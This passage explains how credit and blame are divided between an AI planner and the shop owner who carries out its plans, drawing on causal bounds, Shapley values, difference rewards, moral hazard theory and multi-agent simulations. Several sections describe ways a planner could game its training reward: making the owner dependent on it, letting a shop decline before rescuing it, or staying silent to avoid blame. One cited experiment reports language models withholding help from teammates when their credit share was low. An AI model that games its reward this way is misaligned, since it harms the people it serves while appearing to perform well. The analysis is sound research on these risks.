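Facts about each owner can narrow the range even when adding more owners to the trial cannot. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derives tighter bounds from such facts. Suppose half of the owners in the trial have run a shop for over five years, and succeed 95 percent of the time with the AI plan and 70 percent with their own. The newer owners succeed 65 percent of the time with the AI plan and 10 percent with their own. The overall success rates are still 80 and 40 percent. But only 30 percent of the longer-serving owners fail with their own plan, so at most 30 percent of them can need the AI plan. Among the newer owners the limit is 65 percent, because only that many succeed with the AI plan. Averaging the two limits gives 47.5 percent of all owners. Dividing by the 80 percent who succeed with the AI plan lowers the upper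 bound from 75 to about 59 percent. Partial knowledge of which factors influence which can also help, according to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026).

People who choose for themselves provide a different kind of evidence. The range of 50 to 75 percent applies to owners who got the AI plan by lottery, but the shop's owner chose to subscribe, and subscribers may be unusual. Suppose that outside the trial half of all owners subscribe and 90 percent of them succeed, while 30 percent of the others do. The trial implies that 40 out of 100 owners would succeed with their own plan. The 50 who did not subscribe account for 15 of these, so the other 25 must be among the 50 subscribers. With the AI plan, 45 subscribers succeeded. At least 20 of them needed it, because only 25 subscribers would have succeeded without it, and at most 25 did, because only 25 would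 have failed without it. The range for a successful subscriber is therefore about 44 to 56 percent. It is narrower than the trial's range, and lower because subscribers were more likely than other owners to succeed with their own plan.

Tian and Pearl give a more dramatic case, with invented figures. A man dies after choosing to take a drug, and his family sues the manufacturer. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug died, against 14 of every 1,000 who went without it. Comparing only those two rates would put the chance that the drug killed him at 12.5 percent. Among people free to choose, 2 of every 1,000 users died, against 28 of every 1,000 non-users. If users and non-users are equally numerous, the non-users who died make up 14 of every 1,000 people. According to the trial rate, that is also how many would die if nobody took the drug. So none of the users would have died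 without it, and the two sets of figures together show that the drug certainly killed the man.

### Models that turn a range into one number

Researchers who want a single answer have to make assumptions about what produces the outcomes. They usually use a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable depends on its direct causes and on a noise term for everything unmeasured. In the shop, one equation might give the owner's actions from the plan and her mood, and another might give the month's result from her actions and the state of trade. Once the noise terms have values, the equations determine every other variable.

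Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, use structural causal models to ask whether patients who died would have lived under another treatment. They infer from what happened which values of the noise are plausible, change the action, and then rerun the equations with the inferred noise. In the shop, this would mean returning the owner to the first of the month with her mood and the weather as they were.

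The rerun takes place inside the equations, however, and different equations can fit the same data. Let the noise be one number, U, that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Both of the following models reproduce the trial's rates:

| | AI plan succeeds if | Own plan succeeds if | Share of AI-plan successes that needed the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | U is below 0.80 | U is below 0.40 | 50% |
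| Model B | U is below 0.80 | U is above 0.60 | 75% |

In model A, months differ only in how good they are for trade, and any month good enough for the holiday discount is also good enough for the AI plan. In model B, months that suit one plan tend not to suit the other. Perhaps bundles of flour and oil sell when people cook at home, and the discount works when they go out to celebrate.

The oldest way to choose between them is to assume monotonicity, meaning that the AI plan never turns a success into a failure. This rules out model B and makes the lower bound of 50 percent the answer. It is a strong assumption for a shop, because an owner who follows the AI plan may give up a discount that would have worked. Tian and Pearl offer a partial test. If the assumption holds, the success rate among owners who choose freely must lie between the trial's two rates. In the example with subscribers,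 that rate is 0.60, between 0.40 and 0.80, so the assumption passes. But models without monotonicity also fit those figures, which is why a range of 44 to 56 percent was left.

With more than two possible outcomes, the models can produce stranger results. In an example from Oberst and Sontag, an action leads to four outcomes with probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, and the second one occurs. An alternative action would have changed the probabilities to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. One model that fits these numbers implies that the alternative would have led to the third outcome, even though it makes the third less likely and leaves the second as likely as before. Another model that fits equally well implies that the alternative would have led to the fourth.

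Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability to exclude answers like the third outcome. It allows a different outcome to replace the observed one only if the change of action multiplied that outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. They also supply a model that satisfies the condition, the Gumbel-max model. It scores each possible outcome by adding a random number to the logarithm of its probability, and the outcome with the highest score occurs. Computing the counterfactual means keeping the random numbers and changing only the probabilities.

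Even the Gumbel-max model can produce odd results. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives a small example in which an outcome could have happened but did not. The outcome's probability under the alternative is 0.60, but the model raises it to 0.65 after the observation, as if the outcome's failure to occur made it more likely. The paper adds an assumption that rules out such increases. In this example, the data allow any probability from 0 to 1 without assumptions and exactly 0.60 with both assumptions, so the precision comes entirely from the assumptions.

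Inference is harder for a sequence of decisions, because loose bounds at each step compound. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*. More data can resolve uncertainty about the probabilities, which comes from a limited sample, but more data of the same kind cannot show which causal model is right. They recommend looking for changes of action that would have led to a better result under every model that remains plausible.

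Models of several decision-makers often rely on two further assumptions. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) requires the noise terms to be independent. In the shop, this means that whatever makes the owner override the plan must have nothing to do with whatever makes the month good or bad. The assumption fails if she cancels the markdowns because she hears that a rival is closing, and then gains the rival's customers, since the closure affects both her decision and the month's result. The paper also assumes noise monotonicity, which means that each variable's values can be ordered so that more noise never moves the variable backwards in that order, whatever the circumstances. Model A meets this condition because raising U can only turn success into failure under either plan, but Model B does not, because raising U can also turn failure into success under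 the owner's own plan.

For the owner's decisions, noise monotonicity means that if she follows the AI plan more closely on one day than on another, she would follow any other plan at least as closely on the first day as on the second. An owner who takes up bold plans when she is cheerful and cautious ones when she is worried violates this assumption. Observing her would not reveal the violation, because she never reads both plans on the same day in the same mood. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that a model with noise monotonicity can match any pattern of observed behaviour in the settings they study, so such data can neither refute nor support the assumption.

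Researchers who use these assumptions are frank about their limits. Oberst and Sontag write that theirs "cannot be tested by data" and present their method as a way to pick out cases for experts to review. Triantafyllou and colleagues found that assuming the wrong ordering could cause large errors in a simulated game where they knew the true answers. In a follow-up, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024), Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues concede that assumptions of this type are "often violated in practice" and suggest using bounds instead.

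The same trade-off arises with real experts. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) consider an AI system that gives an expert a shortlist of answers and requires the expert to choose from it. The system does harm when an expert who would have answered correctly alone answers incorrectly with the shortlist. Their stronger assumption is that anyone who finds the right answer on a long list would also have found it on a shorter list that contains it. Under this assumption, harm occurs only when the shortlist omits the right answer and the expert would have chosen it alone. They call the assumption unverifiable because it compares the answers that one expert would give to the same case with two different lists.

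The weaker assumption requires only that experts do at least as well on average with the shorter list, which an experiment can check. Suppose an expert working alone gets 80 of 100 cases right. The shortlist leaves out the right answer in 5 of those 80 cases and includes it in 18 of the 20 she got wrong. The harm is then 5 cases in 100 under the stronger assumption, and anywhere from 5 to 23 under the weaker one.

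One counterfactual about people can be checked directly. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2022) asks what a different expert would have said about the same case. If the experts do not communicate, one expert's answer cannot affect another's, so asking both shows what the second would have said had she been asked instead. A researcher could likewise show the AI plan to ten other shopkeepers and ask which parts each would carry out. Their answers would show something about the reference executor's decisions, even though only one person can run the shop that month. They would not show what the owner would have done with another plan, because she has already read this one.

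### The plan comes before the work

Another problem would remain even if somebody knew the right causal model. Foerster and colleagues' counterfactual baseline changes one agent's action and keeps the others fixed. This makes sense for software agents that act simultaneously, since none of them can react to another's current move. But an executor acts after reading the plan, so changing the plan could also change what the executor does.

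As with the difference reward, an analyst who swaps the AI plan for the holiday discount but keeps the owner's recorded actions describes a month she would never have worked. The swap also leaves the month's result unchanged, because customers never see the plan and respond only to bundles, texts and prices. A planner that acts only through a person would therefore score zero for every plan, good or bad. The earlier counterfactual baseline example, which compared the AI plan (0.80) with a second AI plan (0.60), avoided this because each figure was the owner's success rate when she responded to that plan in her own way.

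Credit for a plan therefore depends on what this owner would do with the AI plan, with the discount, and with every other plan under comparison. Only one of these responses is ever observed. In their notation, Ben-Michael and colleagues include both the decision a judge would make in each case with the recommendation and the one the judge would make without it. Random assignment shows how often judges make each decision on average, but not the pair of decisions for any one case.

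A comparison that lets the person respond to a different plan can credit the planner for what the person did. In a medical example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, an AI system suggests a treatment and a clinician may override it. A different suggestion might have saved the patient only because the clinician would have been alarmed and overridden it. The comparison gives that suggestion full credit for the rescue, although the treatment it named was no better. Likewise, a plan so bad that the owner throws it away and writes her own could look like a success for the planner. This matters a great deal to someone deciding whom to pay or blame, but not to someone deciding which planner to buy, since for that decision only the result counts.

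Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore try to isolate the part of an effect that passes through a particular person. Suppose the shop's planner revises its advice every week. The analyst first works out what the owner would have done each week if the opening advice had been different and she and the planner had continued to react to each other. The analyst then puts those actions into the original month, keeping the planner's advice as it actually was. Any change in the result comes through her behaviour. No experiment can stage this combination, because she would be reacting to advice she did not receive. When such an effect runs over several steps, even its average size generally cannot be worked out from data or experiments alone, so Triantafyllou and colleagues need to assume noise monotonicity to obtain a number.

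### Learning, reading and effort

Both the averages and the models assume that people stay much the same from one case to the next. Tian and Pearl note that their bounds can guide a later decision only if a person's hidden traits stay constant until then. They find this reasonable for a patient's genetic susceptibility to a drug but less so in economic life, where circumstances keep changing.

An executor also learns from the planner. After reading thirty AI plans, an owner may start texting lapsed customers even in months when she has no plan. Those months then improve because of what she learned, so comparing months with and without the planner understates what it contributed. Ben-Michael and colleagues have to rule out such spillover by assuming that a judge's decision in one case does not depend on which earlier cases came with a score. They limit the analysis to first arrests to make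 this more plausible. Researchers can also design trials to measure the effects of repeated exposure.

Owners read the same plan differently, so one plan can become several different treatments. Suppose half of the owners text only the customers they know by name and succeed 90 percent of the time, while the other half text every number they have and succeed 70 percent of the time. The average success rate in the trial would be 80 percent, which is neither group's rate. The same plan would do worse in a town where most owners texted everyone.

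People may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. In a drug trial, a dummy pill can hide who is getting the treatment, but an owner cannot carry out a plan without reading it. The bail trial could hide from the arrested person whether the judge had a score, but it could not hide this from the judge. If owners in a trial work harder whichever plan they get, both success rates rise, and the gap between them can grow or shrink. It could grow, for example, if a lazy owner who would have wasted a good plan carries it out properly because someone is watching.

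Effort can also depend on where the plan came from. An owner may put more work into her own discount because she is proud of it, or into the AI plan because she paid for it. The difference between 0.80 and 0.40 then mixes the quality of the plans with her feelings about who wrote them. A researcher could separate these by presenting the same text to some owners as the work of an AI system and to others as the work of a consultant. The mixed figure is the useful one for an owner deciding whether to subscribe, because her feelings will affect her real results too. A developer who wants to know whether the planner's advice is good needs to measure the two separately.

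### Luck as a third contributor

Even a perfect estimate of what the planner and the owner contribute on average does not account for a single month. The owner with the AI plan succeeds 80 percent of the time, but each month either succeeds or fails, and counts as 1 or 0. Chance makes up the difference. With the Shapley shares from the four-cell table, the accounts look like this:

| | Successful month | Failed month |
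|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Planner | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Owner | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Chance | 0.20 | −0.80 |
| Outcome | 1 | 0 |

Over ten typical months, with eight successes and two failures, the contributions of chance cancel out, but the owner has only one month to judge from. A good plan carried out by a capable person still fails one month in five, so one failed month is weak evidence against either the planner or the person who carried out the plan.

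The table gives the planner an average credit of 0.25 in every month, including months that would have succeeded without it, so it does not identify which successes needed the plan. Whether a success needed the plan depends on what luck the owner would have had with her own plan. Some luck would have been the same. For example, a rival shop that closed on the tenth would have closed whatever the owner was doing. If all luck were like this, the share of successes that needed the plan could still be anywhere from 50 to 75 percent, depending on which plan suits which kind of month. Other luck would have been drawn afresh, such as which customers happened to look at their phones when a text arrived. If all luck were drawn afresh, an owner who succeeded with the AI plan would have had the usual 60 percent chance of failing with her own, so 60 percent of the successes would have needed the plan.

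When software teams are rerun, as in the work of Chen and colleagues, chance events after the restart point can turn out differently, so reruns measure how well an alternative would do on average from that point. Even they do not show what would have happened on the one occasion in dispute.

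## Theorems on fair shares and incentives

If a developer uses credit to train the planner, rather than only to describe last month's results, training favours whatever raises the planner's credit. Similarly, an owner paid according to her credit has a reason to raise it. Whether the shop also benefits depends on the rule used to calculate credit.

### When the planner can change the person

The difference reward does well on this test because anything the planner does that raises its reward raises the team's outcome by the same amount, as long as the planner cannot affect the subtracted term. Tumer and Wolpert call a reward with this property "factored".

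Giving every member the whole team outcome, with nothing subtracted, is factored too, but the subtraction removes noise. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, ran the bar problem with 168 agents. When only one night of the week counted, agents rewarded with the whole outcome took 1,250 weeks to reach the best attendance, five times as long as agents on difference rewards. When all seven nights counted equally, they took more than 30 times as long, because the effects of the 167 other agents obscured each agent's own. A planner has one partner in each shop, but a developer may train it on thousands of shops, some much richer than others. Subtracting what each shop would earn anyway removes most of that variation.

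The guarantee depends on the planner being unable to affect the subtracted term. Within a single month this is plausible, because the owner's success rate with her own holiday discount is whatever it was when the month began. Over a year, the planner's conduct can change how well she does alone. Suppose one version of the planner explains its reasoning, so that she learns to plan, while another only issues instructions, so that she gets out of practice. With invented rates for the end of the year, the rewards would be:

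| Version of the planner | Success with the AI plan | Success on her own | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains its reasoning | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Only issues instructions | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

The second version leaves the owner worse off with the planner and much worse off without it, yet receives more than twice the reward, so training on this reward would favour making her dependent on it. This is an inference from the formula, not an observation of any existing planner. The loss of skill it requires is realistic, however, as *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports.

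The original theory's remedy is a difference reward that resets everything the agent influences (its "effect set") to a fixed default. Wolpert and colleagues prove that this reward is aligned over time. The owner's skill at planning is in the planner's effect set, so the subtracted term has to use the skill she would have had if she had never subscribed. Using her original rate of 0.40 in both rows gives rewards of 0.45 and 0.35, with the higher reward going to the better version.

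A software company can most conveniently test its planner by switching it off for a random sample of subscribers and seeing how far their results fall. That measures the 0.60 and the 0.20 in the table, and so rewards dependence. Comparing subscribers with randomly chosen owners who never had the planner avoids this problem, but the reward still counts only results achieved with the planner. If the owner's skill declined but her success rate with the AI plan stayed at 0.80, the reward would not reflect the loss, and she would discover it only when she cancelled her subscription.

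The owner's difference reward has the same weakness. It compares her with an average shopkeeper who follows the same plan, so she can raise her reward by keeping her customers' names and habits in her head, where a replacement couldn't find them.

### More blame for a better result

Difference rewards also fail to add up to the total, so they cannot divide a fixed sum as the Shapley value can. For a single agent, the Shapley value does not harm incentives. Li and colleagues prove that spreading credit over one agent's successive actions leaves its best policy unchanged, because every share goes to the same agent. With two parties, a rule that moves credit from one to the other changes what each gains by acting differently.

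Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study this for blame. They start from the shortfall, which is the gap between the best result the team could have achieved and the result it did achieve. The comparison is thus with the best available conduct, where the four-cell table uses an ordinary plan and an average shopkeeper. They consider four properties that a rule for dividing the shortfall might have:

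- Efficiency: the blame adds up to the whole shortfall.
- Symmetry: two agents get equal blame if improving either one's conduct would have helped equally, whoever else improved.
- Invariance: an agent gets no blame if improving its conduct would never have helped, whoever else improved.
- Performance monotonicity: if the others' conduct stays the same, an agent that switches to conduct with an equal or better result does not get more blame.

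No rule has all four. The proof uses a small example, adapted here to the shop with some invented details. Suppose the planner and the owner can each propose nothing, a small sale or a large sale, and the shop runs whatever either of them proposes. A large sale earns an extra $2,000. A small sale earns $900 and uses up the customers' spare cash, so a large sale in the same month adds nothing.

| | Owner proposes nothing | Owner proposes a small sale | Owner proposes a large sale |
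|---|---|---|---|
| Planner proposes nothing | $0 | $900 | $2,000 |
| Planner proposes a small sale | $900 | $900 | $900 |
| Planner proposes a large sale | $2,000 | $900 | $2,000 |

If neither proposes anything, the shortfall is $2,000. Either could have closed it alone, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets $1,000 of the blame. Now suppose the planner proposes a small sale while the owner still proposes nothing. The shop earns $900 and the shortfall drops to $1,100. No proposal from the owner would have improved this result, so by invariance she gets no blame. By efficiency the planner then gets all $1,100, which is $100 more than before, even though the result is $900 better.

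The Shapley value has the first three properties, so it assigns exactly this blame. By acting, the planner removed the owner's chance to put things right, so she has no share of the blame. A planner trained to minimize its Shapley blame would learn to stay silent in such a case.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also found the problem in a simulation that resembles a person overriding advice. One agent steers across a grid with dangerous squares. A second agent can override each move for a small penalty, and decides when to do so by predicting how the first agent behaves. The second agent helps the team most when its prediction is accurate, so a rule that rewards good performance should blame it least in that case. Under the Shapley value, however, its blame was lowest for an inaccurate prediction.

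Their compromise, called average participation, gives up part of efficiency. For each group of agents, it calculates how much of the shortfall the group could have closed by improving together. It splits this amount equally among the group's members, leaving out anyone whose conduct could never have mattered, and then averages over all the groups. With two parties there are three groups: the planner alone, the owner alone, and both together. The table compares average participation with the Shapley value and with a rule that assigns each party the blame for everything it could have fixed alone, which resembles the difference reward.

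| Rule | Planner's blame if it proposes nothing | Planner's blame if it proposes a small sale | Total blame in the two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it could have fixed alone | $2,000 | $1,100 | $4,000, then $1,100 |
| Shapley value | $1,000 | $1,100 | $2,000, then $1,100 |
| Average participation | $1,000 | $733 | $2,000, then $733 |

Average participation never assigns more blame than there is shortfall, and here it lowers the planner's blame when the planner improves. But better performance can raise blame unless the same agents could have mattered before and after the change. In the example the owner stops mattering, so the result depends on the numbers. If a small sale earned only $300, the planner's blame would rise from $1,000 to $1,133.

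It also leaves some of the shortfall unassigned, $367 in the case of the $900 sale. The unassigned share is largest when people could have done better only by coordinating. If the planner and the owner would both have had to change, each gets a sixth of the blame and nobody gets the other two thirds. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that assigning too little blame can encourage bad conduct by reducing the penalties for it. They conclude that no method is best for every purpose.

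### Credit for the smaller result

A more recent theorem concerns credit for success when one party chooses how to achieve it. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, consider work that builds on other people's work. For example, a software engineer can add a feature by using an existing open-source library or writing everything herself. Suppose the version built on the library is worth 1, all of it due to the library's author, while the engineer's own version is worth 0.01, all of it due to her. A fair rule gives her no credit for the first and 0.01 for the second. If she cares only about credit, she writes her own version, which is worth a hundredth as much. The same holds if 0.01 is replaced by any smaller positive number, so the loss can be arbitrarily close to the whole value.

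Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that no fair rule can fix this by giving her some credit, when she uses the library, for the version she could have written. They require a fair rule to satisfy efficiency, a null player rule for people who would contribute nothing by any route, and submodularity, under which overlapping contributions earn no extra credit for being counted together. Submodularity is weaker than the additivity axiom, so the theorem covers the Shapley value, including versions that credit people in chronological order.

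The argument is easiest to follow with additivity, which lets us account separately for the value of the route she took and the value of the routes she did not take. In the second account, the actual product is worth nothing, so the credits sum to zero, and since no one can receive negative credit, everyone gets zero. Adding the two accounts therefore leaves each person with only the credit from the route taken.

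An AI planner faces a similar choice when it decides how much to rely on the executor. Suppose the second AI plan consists of step-by-step instructions that almost anyone can follow. The owner succeeds with it 60 percent of the time, and an average shopkeeper succeeds 55 percent of the time.

| | Average shopkeeper | The owner | Total gain over 0.20 | Planner's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
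| Original AI plan | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Step-by-step plan | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.275 |

The step-by-step plan makes little use of what the owner knows and gives her a quarter fewer successful months than the original plan. It still earns the planner more credit, because less of the gain depends on her. A planner trained on its Shapley value would therefore send the step-by-step plan, while one trained on its difference reward would send the original, since that reward is 0.40 for the original and 0.20 for the step-by-step plan.

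The theorem shows that such cases exist, not that they are common, and it relies on assumptions that a planner and an executor may not meet. It assumes that credit is never negative and that adding a contributor never lowers the value of the result. But a careless executor can ruin a good plan, and a bad plan can leave an owner worse off than her own discount would have. The theorem also assumes that one party picks the route, whereas the owner can override the instructions and text the customers she knows. It allows counterfactuals in setting up the calculation, such as the reference plan in the four-cell table. It rules out only adjustments for routes not taken that are made after the value of every group's contribution is settled.

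Without submodularity, fairness and good incentives can coexist. Doron-Arad and Mossel give a rule that splits the value of the actual result equally among everyone who could have contributed by any route. Under this rule, the engineer gets half of 1 for using the library and half of 0.01 for writing her own version, so she uses the library. In the shop, the planner would get 0.30 for the original plan and 0.20 for the step-by-step one. The division is crude, however, because someone who contributed very little, or whose work nobody used, gets as much as the person who did nearly everything.

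### Effort that nobody can see

Equal shares encourage the planner to pick the best plan because half of a larger gain is more than half of a smaller one. That reasoning fails when a larger gain also takes more effort. Suppose another hour of the owner's work would bring in $20, and she would work it for anything over $15. If half goes to the software company, she keeps $10 and won't work the hour. Raising her share to 80 percent gives her $16, which is enough, but leaves the company with $4 of every $20 that its own extra work brings in.

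*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom 1982) shows that no other split solves the problem when effort is costly and nobody can observe how hard each member worked, so that pay can depend only on the team's total output. No rule that divides the whole output among two or more members can get all of them to put in the efficient amount of effort, which is the amount that maximizes total output minus the cost of effort.

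*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the proof. At the efficient level, a member who slacks off slightly and costs the team $1 saves about $1 worth of effort. To deter this, the member's pay has to fall by at least $1. But only the team's output is visible, so nobody can tell who slacked off, and everyone's pay has to fall by $1. With two members, total pay must fall by $2 when output has fallen by only $1, which is impossible under a rule that pays out exactly the output. The argument covers every formula for the shares, not just fixed percentages.

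This also explains how difference rewards can give both parties the right incentive. They credit each party with the full effect of what it does, so the rewards total 0.90 for a gain of 0.60. Someone in a business would have to fund the extra 0.30, but in software training a reward is only a number.

Border describes a scheme that works by paying out less than the total. Each member gets a fixed bonus, larger than the cost of the effort, if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing if it falls short. A member who slacks therefore loses the whole bonus. Somebody outside the team has to keep what is left over, and Holmstrom argues that this gives firms with outside owners an advantage over partnerships. Border's version leaves out luck. In the shop, a month with the AI plan fails one time in five even when the owner does her usual work, so such a scheme would sometimes deny both parties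 their bonuses when neither had slacked.

Another solution is to make effort visible. In *Moral Hazard in Sequential Teams*, Strausz shows that if members act one after another and see what the earlier ones did, even imperfectly, some rules divide the whole output and still produce efficient effort. The owner reads the plan before she acts, but whether that is enough depends on how much the plan reveals about the work behind it, such as how carefully the company tested the planner on shops like hers.

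The theorem also does not apply if only one party's effort needs encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025), which models mixed teams of people and AI, assumes that an AI worker always makes an effort and describes this as a common view. On that assumption, an ordinary subscription is efficient, because the owner pays the company a flat fee, keeps every extra dollar she earns, and so works the additional hour. But the company's staff still have to maintain and improve the planner, and a flat fee rewards them for this only if better plans win or keep subscribers.

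AI systems do not always behave as the assumption requires. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built Holmström's problem into a text game. A model could earn 0.35 points by doing its own task, or give those up and spend further points to uncover a danger facing a teammate. Helping made the team succeed, which was worth 1 point. When uncovering the danger took 0.10 points, helping lowered the model's score by 0.45 before it received its share of the team's point. Helping therefore always benefited the team, but it benefited the model only if that share was above 45 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol switched from never helping just below the predicted threshold to always helping just above it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra also switched close to the threshold, while Claude Fable 5 helped in 98 percent of the cases where helping lowered its own score. The models knew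 their payoffs and had scripted software teammates, so the game shows how they respond to stated incentives, not how hard a planner works for a shop owner. But it means that a developer who gives a planner a share of the credit cannot assume the planner will make an effort.

A hired executor poses a different problem from an owner, because a worker who gets a fixed reward for each correct result bears the whole cost of checking the AI system's advice and may gain little from it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, work out when such a worker should simply accept the advice:

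accept if AI's accuracy ≥ worker's accuracy − cost of effort / (reward for a correct answer + penalty for a wrong one)

If a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one carries no penalty, and working out the answer takes effort worth 1 penny, a worker gains more by accepting advice that is right 70 percent of the time than by working alone and being right 85 percent of the time. The extra accuracy is worth 0.9 pence, which is less than the effort, so a worker who accepts the advice is neither lazy nor mistaken.

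Holstein and colleagues tested two remedies on 180 people who classified distorted images with an AI system's help. The maximum pay was the same for everyone. One group got 6 pence for each correct answer. Another got 3 pence, plus 3 more for each image they solved correctly on their own. The last group got 3 pence, plus 6 more for solving an image on their own when the AI system's confidence was low. This targeted bonus reduced overreliance on the AI system and improved the joint results. The bonus for all independent work led people to sacrifice accuracy for the bonus by working alone on images where the AI system would have done better.

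## Simulations in which every agent is software

When every member of a team is a program, researchers can train the same team several times with different credit formulas and compare the results. They can also replay the team's work to check whether the credit was right.

### StarCraft battles

Early tests of COMA and its successors used battles in the StarCraft video games, with a separate program controlling each unit. Li and colleagues trained such teams with Shapley values and compared their method with COMA in six kinds of battle. COMA won nearly all its battles in the two simplest kinds, where every unit was of the same type. With five units of two types on each side, COMA won 45 percent of battles and the Shapley method won 100 percent. With eight units on each side, COMA won 3 percent and the Shapley method 90 percent. When the enemy had a ninth unit, COMA won none and the Shapley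 method 20 percent.

The Shapley method did worse in battles with one especially dangerous enemy, which every unit needed to attack first. It won 60 percent of these, while a method that does not use Shapley values won 90 percent. Li and colleagues think their method helps most when units have to coordinate, for example by shielding one another.

Both methods get their counterfactuals from a critic, the network that predicts the team's future reward, rather than by replaying battles. Li and colleagues compute each unit's credit at each moment from five randomly chosen groups of units. The teams still played 20,000 training battles, or 50,000 for the hardest kind. The method also relies on the critic's predictions being right for actions the units did not take, and win rates do not test those predictions directly.

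### Replaying a wildfire

The alternative to a critic is to calculate the difference reward exactly. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, note that this requires either complete knowledge of how the team's reward works or a simulator that can be reset. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, built such a simulator. In it, four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a fire on a 64-by-64 grid for up to 100 steps. At each step, every agent picks one of 20 combinations of a move and a firefighting action, such as wetting a cell or clearing a strip of ground.

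To calculate an agent's difference reward, the simulator reruns the step without that agent's firefighting. Every agent's moves, the other agents' firefighting and the random numbers that govern the fire's spread stay the same. The reward is the burning that the agent prevented in that step, divided by the size of the map. An agent that wets a cell that a teammate is already wetting gets no reward. The simulator replays every step once per agent, which adds up to as many as three million replayed steps in a training run.

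In a test under slightly different rules, Moghaddasi gave the two versions of a step independent random numbers instead of reusing the same ones, and the variance of the credit became 934 times larger. Nearly half of the credits came out negative, although firefighting in this simulator can never increase the burning. Comparing two months in a shop is more like using independent random numbers, because chance events differ from month to month.

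Moghaddasi then trained teams eight times with each of four kinds of reward and tested them on 30 new fires. The burn score is the time that cells spent burning, capped and averaged over the map, so lower is better.

| Reward used in training | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Credit from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |
| Shared reward, the same for every agent | 26.6% |
| Local reward, for treating cells on or next to the fire | 24.7% |
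| Difference reward from replay | 20.9% |

Difference rewards beat each of the others in all eight matched pairs of training runs. The local reward takes little compute because it needs no replay, but it credits two agents for treating the same cell and credits work that saves nothing. Difference rewards had a larger advantage when ground crews had to refill their water and could start a cleared strip from burned ground. The scores were 11.3 percent for difference rewards, 17.5 for the local reward and 21.2 for the shared reward.

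The critic's failure matters when people carry out the plans, because a critic needs no replays and so could in principle learn from a shop's records. Moghaddasi checked four critics by replaying each of an agent's 20 possible actions to the end of the fire. The critics predicted the team's results well, with an R² above 0.9, where 1 is perfect. But the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. They also ranked the 20 actions in almost the same order for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, and so did untrained critics.

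A critic can predict results well but still assign credit wrongly, because chance events can affect a fire far more than any one agent's action. Records of the agents' actions also don't show what other actions would have achieved. Similarly, a program might accurately predict a shop's profit from its location and the season without learning what the AI plan added.

Checking the critics took many more replays per decision than training the teams did. Moghaddasi ran 16 replays per action, or 320 for one agent at one moment. For one critic, the number rose to 256 per action, or 5,120 in all, which was enough to measure the size of the credit but not to rank the agent's actions reliably. If each replay took a month in the shop, 5,120 of them would take more than 400 years.

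### Correct at each step, wrong in total

Even an exact difference reward can mislead a program that learns from more than one step. Moving toward a fire does not by itself prevent any burning, so an agent rewarded only for the current step would get no reward for moving. The learning algorithm therefore adds the rewards of later steps to each action's score. But those later rewards depend on how bad the fire has become, which the agent's earlier actions affect.

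In this example with invented numbers, a small fire will spread to two more cells in the first step and, if nobody stops it, to six more in the second. An agent standing beside it can put it out at once or wait a step.

| | Credit in step 1 | Credit in step 2 | Total credit | Cells lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the fire out at once | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Waits, then puts it out | 0 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

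Every credit in the table is correct for its own step. In the second row, the agent does save six cells in step 2, given the fire it faces by then, but the total rewards it for letting the fire grow. A planner with a monthly difference reward would have the same problem over a year, since it could earn more by letting a shop decline and then rescuing it than by keeping it healthy. The same flaw rewarded a planner for making the owner dependent on it.

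Castellini and colleagues' proof that adding up difference rewards does not bias training has a gap. It treats the subtracted terms as independent of the agent's current action, which is true only in the current step. Like COMA, their version of difference rewards subtracts an average over the agent's usual actions, and this produces a different error. In any situation, the agent's credits for its usual actions average to zero, so the later credits add only noise. On average, the agent learns only from the immediate effect of each action.

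*Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) describes a related problem with a different kind of credit, in which a network learns a reward for the team and divides it among the agents. For a single decision, training each agent on its own share improves the team's learned reward just as training on the whole reward would. Over several decisions, an agent's action can change what its teammates earn later, and its own share doesn't include that effect. The possible error from this omission grows with the number of steps remaining.

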